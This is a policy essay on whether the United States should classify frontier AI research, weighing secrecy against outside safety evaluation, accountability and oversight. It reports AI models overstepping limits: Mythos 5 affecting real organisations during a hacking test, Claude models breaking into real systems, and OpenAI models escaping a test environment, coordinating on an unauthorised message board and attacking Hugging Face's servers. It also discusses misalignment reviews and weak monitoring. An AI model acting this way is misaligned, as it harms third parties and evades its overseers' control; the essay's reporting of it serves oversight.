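China has already begun to restrict its own AI researchers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. China's state secrets law, which Beijing tightened in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology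 and requires people who handle state secrets to get approval to travel abroad. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

These measures suggest that China might respond to American classification by classifying more of its own research. Chinese companies have published many of their weights and methods, which American laboratories can use for free. DeepSeek's paper on R1, for example, was useful to laboratories outside China. If both countries closed their research, the United States would lose this source of information, and that loss should be counted in *d*.

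### Whether hidden research would make agreements harder

Secrecy would make a deal to slow down AI harder to verify, because each side would have to show the other what its laboratories were doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything their chips do and publish a summary. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down devotes 66% of its computing power to making models more capable, and a company that is slowing down devotes 20%. They admit that companies could cheat the basic version, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors with clearances could still check a classified project's logs, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe auditors whom the American government had vetted and sworn to secrecy.

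Laboratories have started to share some of the necessary data voluntarily. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. He suggested that each laboratory promise not to pass certain levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's record and discussed the measure's weaknesses. A broad secrecy law would probably have prevented both disclosures. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish admitted that disclosing Anthropic's computing figures weakened its competitive position, but he thought the subject had become too important to keep them private.

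Those same figures also support secrecy. Some plans for an international slowdown would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this looks much less safe if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations. A hidden project would be easier to run, and a published method could make it easier still. One commenter replied that McCandlish was talking about most of the year's models, so the most capable ones may have needed more. This weakens the argument, but it still holds because better methods will keep lowering the requirement.

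Secrecy may be more useful to a country that is slowing down than to one that is racing. tilmanr and Schaeffer consider how the gap would change if American companies slowed their research without a deal with China. Each leak would then help China catch up with a leader that was no longer extending its lead, and it would be worth guarding the abilities that China could develop only with American help. They would start with distillation, because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is easier to fix than the other channels.

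## What outside safety research would lose

Classification would slow the laboratories, but it would harm outside safety research much more. Evaluators at non-profits, universities and foreign governments can work today because a company gives them access under an ordinary contract, or because anyone can use the model. Most of them probably have no security clearance, and their work is of little use to others unless they can publish it.

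### What outsiders contribute

Outsiders test models in ways the developer hasn't tried. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic then investigated the transcripts itself.

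Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department briefly barred foreigners from using in June. If that order had become permanent, the British testers would have needed a licence. If the model had been classified, the American and British governments could have agreed to share it, as they share some nuclear secrets, but the institute would have needed American permission to publish its findings.

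American laboratories might lose some of their best testers if foreigners were excluded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI may still have found flaws and reported them privately.

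More testers also make rare failures easier to find. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it in ten runs and about a 95% chance in 300. A failure that only appears in unusual situations may never show up in the developer's own tests, however often the developer repeats them.

Outsiders also check developers' claims, and sometimes preparing for a check is enough to reveal something the developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August its staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They noticed the set while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious,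 according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Outsiders make mistakes too. One outside partner had built all the tests involved, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic notified everyone whose systems its models had entered. Under a born-secret rule, the transcripts of those intrusions would be secret because they are data about the use of a frontier model, so the company might not be allowed to tell a victim how the model got in.

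Outside researchers also repeat experiments. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. They trained the model through OpenAI's public service. Other researchers got similar results with open models, and OpenAI's own staff later studied the cause. If the first team had worked on a classified project, need-to-know rules would probably have confined the discovery to that project, and another laboratory could have trained a model on similar data without knowing the risk.

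Finally, outsiders publish methods that every laboratory can use. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a public index of what models can do. Anthropic tracks its own progress with a version of this index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A classified index would help only the laboratories whose staff could see it, and nobody else could check whether it measured anything useful.

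### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's safety claims in 2026, usually with access to nonpublic material. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

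In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

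The next assessment went much deeper. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny reports that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

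METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

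The hidden material mattered because the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

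In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader of only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

In both of these later reviews, the private evidence made METR more worried than the public evidence would have. Two reviews of one company don't establish a general rule, but they are a good reason to let outsiders see evidence that a developer doesn't publish.

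Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, and a government would give much the same reason for classifying the evidence. But the redactions did more damage than they would have if the result had been clearer. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Outside researchers might find a better interpretation, but they can't do so without seeing the evidence.

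Under classification, the evaluators would first have needed clearances, and the government would have decided which evaluators to sponsor. An average Top Secret case takes about three times as long as METR's whole assessment did, and the models would have changed before the clearances came through. An official would then have decided what METR could publish, and might have barred it from saying that anything had been left out.

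### The terms for embedded assessors

Anthropic made its arrangement with METR more formal in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and compared its members to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but, unlike in the earlier misalignment review, cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

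OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms seem better for finding unexpected problems, because a team with broad access can follow them into parts of the company that nobody thought to include in a contract. OpenAI's terms bring in more kinds of expertise and make the company less dependent on one evaluator's judgement. METR works at both companies, so it may be able to compare them, but any blind spot it has would affect both.

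Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders who read METR's report can't repeat its analysis of data that only METR has seen, so embedded assessment can't replace ordinary public research.

The companies also still choose their own examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the developers or assessors they select. That is overstated, because the British institute doesn't work for Anthropic. But a company that disliked METR's conclusions could decline to renew its access, whereas no American bank picks its own federal examiner. Classification would give this choice to the government, which would be an improvement only if the officials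 who chose the evaluators weren't also running the programme under review.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, a government body that could check American models for the public, has stopped publishing its work. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the president's new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The instruction came amid fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government.

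An Associated Press investigation in November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

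The halt was only partial at first. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July and published the main findings. Later that month it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Even CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models seem to have shrunk. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI reportedly no longer published results on propaganda and censorship. The administration had told CAISI to study both in its AI Action Plan.

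A testing centre that publishes the flaws of foreign models but nothing about American ones will struggle to persuade anyone abroad that it is neutral. American customers also lose information about the models they are most likely to use. Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

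An instruction to CAISI, a small agency, was enough to stop its reports without classifying them, and another instruction could reverse that. Classified results would be harder to release because someone would have to declassify them first.

### Safety work inside the fence

Supporters of classification can reply that safety research would continue in secret. Laboratories would keep their own safety teams, and evaluators with clearances could see everything, including the evidence that METR had to leave out of its report. This argument is serious because nuclear weapons laboratories have done excellent safety work in secret, and some tests of dangerous abilities can only be done properly with secret reference material.

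Secrecy put workers at risk at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. The army told most of them nothing about what they were making. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited to check on the work and found large tanks of uranium solution. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never have enough in one place to be dangerous. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far better at splitting uranium. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but in water less than one kilogram can be enough. An accident would probably not have caused a large explosion, but the burst of radiation could have killed people nearby.

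Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger. By his account, which he gave many years later and may have embellished, Oppenheimer told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety at the plant unless the staff there knew how the process worked. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. The engineers then redesigned the plant to keep the uranium safely spread out.

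People inside the project already knew all the relevant facts, but compartmentation kept those who understood neutrons away from those who filled the tanks. They avoided an accident because someone with enough authority broke that separation. A classified AI programme could easily separate its staff in the same way. For example, a team that knows training on insecure code can corrupt a model's behaviour might not be allowed to know what data another team is using.

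The Drell panel of 1990 is much better evidence for the reply. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with security clearances, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of American nuclear weapons. Foster had once run the Livermore laboratory, so they were not complete outsiders, but none of them ran the programme they were judging. They found that only about half the weapons in the stockpile had modern electrical safety systems, and only about a quarter had the type of explosive least likely to go off in an accident.

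They were particularly worried about the Trident II, a submarine missile. Its warheads sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate, and they contained a more sensitive explosive. New three-dimensional computer simulations had also shown that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than weapon designers had thought. In December 1990 the committee published an unclassified version of the report.

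The panel succeeded because its members could examine the whole programme, reported to Congress rather than to the weapons agencies, and could publish their main conclusions. Even so, the system was slow. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, warned in 1974 that older bombs and missiles carried by aircraft might not be safe in a fire or crash. The Air Force kept one of these missiles, the SRAM-A, on bombers ready for take-off until June 1990, when the defence secretary removed it after the laboratories' concerns reached Congress and the newspapers. The Navy never replaced the sensitive explosive in the Trident warhead with the safer kind.

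A warhead stays in service for decades, so a review that comes sixteen years late can still be useful. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so outsiders with security clearances would have to be in place before it was finished, and they would need the authority to look at anything.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar proposal. It objects that the NSA's director both helps set the secret standard for the most worrying hacking abilities and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure buildings and experts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the government, so they would be better at catching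 technical errors than at telling the Pentagon unwelcome news. The Drell panel was better placed to deliver such news because it answered to a committee of Congress.

### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

Another reply is that some safety research helps attackers, even when the researchers mean well. The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research is the best test of this claim because the findings were frightening and the argument was mostly public.

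H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each produced a flu virus with H5N1 genes that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to look for. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

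This compromise failed, though it sounds sensible. Public health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed to know the mutations so they could look for them in samples, but nobody had a workable system for sharing the details only with those officials. Reviewers had already read the papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay.

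In March the American board changed its mind after reviewing revised papers, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence, which it granted in April. Both papers were out by the end of June.

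Nobody is known to have used the published results to make a weapon. That is only weak evidence that publishing was safe, since few people have both the skill and the wish to make one. The board was right that the risk deserved attention, and the case supports secrecy for some details. But the researchers and their funders should have agreed before the experiments on who would receive the results. An AI laboratory that asks its staff to look for ways to make a pathogen, or to break a widely used cipher, can also decide in advance who will receive what they find.

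### Which findings need secrecy

Whether a finding needs secrecy depends on what an attacker could do with it and whether defenders can act without the details. The table applies these two criteria to the kinds of safety findings that outsiders produce, and its entries are judgements.

| Finding | What an attacker or rival gains | What hiding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A working way round a model's safeguards | A method to use at once, until someone fixes it | Little for a few weeks, if every affected developer knows; more if nobody fixes it |
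| A model's correct instructions for making a weapon | Possibly a great deal | Little, because a general warning conveys the danger |
| The questions in a safety test | Some help with cheating, since a developer could train a model on them | Other evaluators can't repeat the test |
| How often a model misbehaves, or an account of an incident | Very little | Nearly all its value to users, victims and other developers |
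| A new way to test or monitor models | Some help in evading it | Other laboratories can't use it, and nobody outside can find its faults |
| Evidence of how fast AI is speeding up research | Hints about which methods work | The public can't check whether a company has crossed its own warning threshold |

There are good reasons to keep the first two kinds of finding secret, though only the weapon instructions need to stay secret permanently. Hiding a record of misbehaviour does almost nothing for security. If the British institute had kept its nine bad runs secret, other companies would have had less reason to check whether their own test networks were connected to the internet.

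Evidence about the pace of research is the hardest to sort into secret and public. The details that Anthropic redacted could plausibly help a competitor, but they could also help the public judge how soon AI might improve itself with little human help. A company could publish the rate of progress and its uncertainty without revealing the methods behind that progress, much as METR did. This works only if readers trust the evaluator and know how much it left out, so the evaluator's right to disclose redactions needs more protection than any single piece of evidence.

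## Public accountability and democratic control

An outside evaluator can warn the public that a model is dangerous, but can't make a company or a government act. That takes accountability and democratic control. Accountability means that the people in charge have to explain their decisions and can face punishment for bad ones. Democratic control means that elected bodies set the rules.

A country can have democratic control without public accountability, or the reverse. If Congress passed a public law telling the NSA to review AI models in secret, elected representatives would have made the rule, but voters could not find out whether the agency applied it fairly. A regulator that published all its decisions, and whose head the president could fire, would be accountable even if it had written most of its own rules.

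Secrecy hurts accountability immediately, because nobody can punish a decision they don't know about. It weakens democratic control more slowly, because legislators can still vote but depend on what the agency chooses to tell them. The federal system for reviewing frontier models in 2026 does badly on both accountability and democratic control, although the government has classified very little AI research.

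### Who can read the federal rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text is public in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other outsiders get it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The order disclaims any mandatory licence and creates no rights enforceable in court.

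The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the aim of the review as an "early look" at powerful models. That is a good reason for the review. It is also a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. But it doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret.

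On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the procedure, called the framework, was finished. The official admitted that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit to get the document. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

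Leaked details of the White House's AI vetting plan included an exemption for lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). There may be good reasons for the exemption, since officials can't easily review a model that anyone can download. But anyone can also remove an open model's safeguards, so the exemption deserved a public argument before it took effect.

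*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish its AI framework. The Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which agree on very little else, both signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories argued that more public discussion would help the government keep its lead over China.

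The government answered Protect Democracy's request on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The framework is seven pages long. The record the government cited as covering its legal authority was a draft of the executive order from May. Most of the rest were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early.

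The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. Either the official in August was wrong, or somebody has classified at least part of the framework since. The general classification order lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. The government also argued that release could cause "grave damage", which doesn't exactly match the wording of any of the order's three levels, though this may only be careless drafting. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims.

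The table shows who is known to have seen what.

| Who | The framework | The classified test and threshold | The trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and White House | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The largest AI companies | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read a draft | Results, when officials choose to share them | Those cleared for a company's own model |
| Open-source developers | Mostly not | No sign that they have | No sign that they have |
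| Congress | Not by September, according to Protect Democracy | Unknown; cleared committees could ask | Unknown |
| Courts | Only if a judge orders it in a lawsuit | Only if a judge orders it | Only if a judge orders it |
| The public | No | No | No |

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) offers a useful test of such a system: a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model covered, what happens when the 30 days run out, who gets early access and why, how to challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. She points out that the government has published the thresholds in its export rules for decades while keeping its methods of assessment secret. In 1995, an exporter could find out that a 40-bit key was usually acceptable without learning how the NSA broke codes.

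The European Union also claims access to frontier models, but RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office acts under a published statute. Anyone can read what the office may demand, and members of the European Parliament voted on those powers.

### The models officials have slowed

The June order calls the scheme voluntary, but companies have good reason to cooperate. On 26 June, two weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

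VandeHei reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He attributed the rejection or withdrawal of several models to the administration in general, so it isn't clear that the NSA made those decisions. He named neither the models nor his sources. Overall, he called the cooperation smart and proactive.

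If officials did reject a model, the legal force of that rejection is unclear. Just Security argued that a licensing system would need a statute, so a rejection may work only because the company chooses to comply. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime in June. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion.

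The left-leaning think tank worries about favouritism. For example, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee, or it could block a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, and the article concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't tell whether it was. Officials who stopped a dangerous model would get no credit, and their successors could not learn from the case.

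The NSA's role will probably grow. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). With CAISI's public reports halted, an intelligence agency is becoming the main federal evaluator of frontier models. The NSA has the skills to evaluate them, but it has never had to explain its decisions to ordinary customers.

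### State laws that require disclosure

State legislatures have instead required more openness from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

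If the federal government classified an incident, federal law would override these duties, and a company could not describe the incident to a state official who had no clearance. California's law would mostly not conflict with this, because it already lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security or comply with federal law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company could therefore comply with both federal and state law by publishing a safety framework that contains very little.

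States have lost this kind of dispute before. In 2006 officials in several states tried to find out whether phone companies had given customers' records to the NSA, and the Justice Department sued to stop them. In 2008 Congress barred states from investigating such assistance or requiring companies to disclose it. A classification decision could have much the same effect without a vote in Congress.

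In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. On the same day, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. If the models had belonged to a classified project, California might have received little more than a report that an incident had happened.

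The federal and state systems also cover different models. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) notes that the states define frontier models by computing power, whereas the federal definition depends on classified benchmarks. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is public, but it may be out of date, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 reportedly needed less. The federal test is probably better at finding dangerous models, but states can't copy it because legislators can't write a secret threshold into a public law.

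OpenAI has proposed replacing the state laws with a single federal one. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warns of a gap in oversight if Congress removes the state rules before federal evaluators have working methods. Broad classification could open a similar gap sooner, since the state rules would remain law but produce little information.

### How much the government over-classifies

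Officials risk their careers by classifying too little but rarely suffer for classifying too much. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told Congress that perhaps half of all classified information didn't need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said the same of three-quarters of the classified material he had read. These are impressions, and nobody has checked a random sample of all government secrets. But both officials had seen a great deal of classified material and had no obvious reason to overstate the problem.

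The amount of classified material also grows as people reuse existing secrets. In fiscal 2012, agencies reported about 73,000 original decisions to classify information and about 95 million occasions when staff put existing secrets into new documents or messages, or roughly 1,300 reuses for each original decision. The classification system cost the government and its contractors about $18 billion in fiscal 2017.

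Some over-classification protects officials instead of the country. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American atomic programme injected 18 people, mostly hospital patients, with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it and set safe limits for workers. At most one of them gave informed consent. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep secret any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

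In 1993, Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* publicly identified several of the patients in the radiation research. President Clinton then appointed an advisory committee, which reported in 1995 that officials had hidden some of the research to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Doctors had openly published much of the research in ordinary journals. Secrecy still did the most harm to the people who most needed the information, because some patients and their families never learned what had happened.

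The current classification order forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment. But nobody can tell that an official has broken this rule without seeing the document. A record of a government AI model misbehaving would be both embarrassing and plausibly sensitive, so an official could honestly cite its sensitivity while caring mostly about preventing embarrassment.

### Oversight by committees of Congress

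Supporters of classification can answer that cleared representatives would watch the programme on the public's behalf. Congress tried this with nuclear weapons in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee came to control nearly all nuclear legislation, which gave it far more power than most oversight bodies.

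The committee sometimes used that power very well. In late 1960, several members toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, in some cases with only one American sentry to prevent an unauthorized takeoff. They reported this in secret to the new president, John F. Kennedy. Their report led him to order coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, even though the public knew almost nothing about the problem.

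But the committee's members also championed the programme. They pressed for more weapons and more reactors, and the few legislators who knew enough to criticise the Commission had often built their careers on its success. Their colleagues could not check their judgement without the same access. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after years of complaints that it was too close to the industry it was supposed to oversee. Members of an AI committee would face the same temptation, especially if they believed the United States was in a race with China.

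Members of today's intelligence committees may also be unable to correct false public statements about secret programmes. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from his committee work that this was false, but he could not say so without revealing a secret. Committee members had known about the NSA's phone-records programme for years, but Congress ended it in its existing form only in 2015, after Edward Snowden had leaked it to the public in June 2013.

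Fewer than 50 of the 535 members of Congress sit on the two intelligence committees. That may be enough to supervise spying, but frontier AI also affects jobs, schools, elections and the courts. If the research were classified, the members who write laws on those subjects would have to rely on hints from colleagues. Even under the present, mostly unclassified system, senators have had to ask for basic facts by letter. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two of them wanted to know how much the industry had influenced the framework.

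The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined, and that Congress could decide whether to require testing by law. To make that choice, members need to know how many models officials have reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, but they don't need to see the secret benchmark.

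### Inspectors general and the courts

Inspectors general investigate their own agencies, can normally read classified files, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They are good at checking whether staff followed a rule, but if the rule exists only as an understanding between officials and a few companies, an inspector has nothing to compare staff conduct with. De Mooy suggests requiring a report to an inspector general or Congress whenever the reviewers fail to publish what they should.

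The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Courts are more independent but reluctant to question claims of secrecy. In October 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge in private, so the judge ruled for the widows.

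In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned that ruling by six votes to three. It held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and that a judge should not always insist on reading the evidence to check. The justices never read the accident report. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

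The government declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and a failure to install heat shields that the Air Force had ordered for that type of aircraft, but gave no real description of the secret equipment. The families asked to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. It reasoned that officials might honestly have feared that details about the aircraft and its mission would help an enemy. That is possible, but the report would also have helped the widows prove negligence, and no judge had weighed their need for it against the security risk.

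If a hospital sued after a classified AI model damaged its systems, the test records would probably be the best evidence of whether the developer had known about the risk. Under *Reynolds*, the government could keep those records out of court, and the hospital might lose however strong its case was. Judges have somewhat more power in freedom-of-information cases, because Congress gave them express authority in 1974 to read disputed documents in private. Protect Democracy's lawsuit may therefore still produce the seven pages.

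### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

When official overseers fail, the public often depends on an insider willing to complain. An intelligence employee may take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it to the intelligence committees through the head of the agency. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Congress found out because the inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and it became public within weeks. The process worked, but it depended on the inspector general's willingness to take a risk, and Trump dismissed him the following April.

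AI companies have had a similar dispute without any classified information. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

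The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

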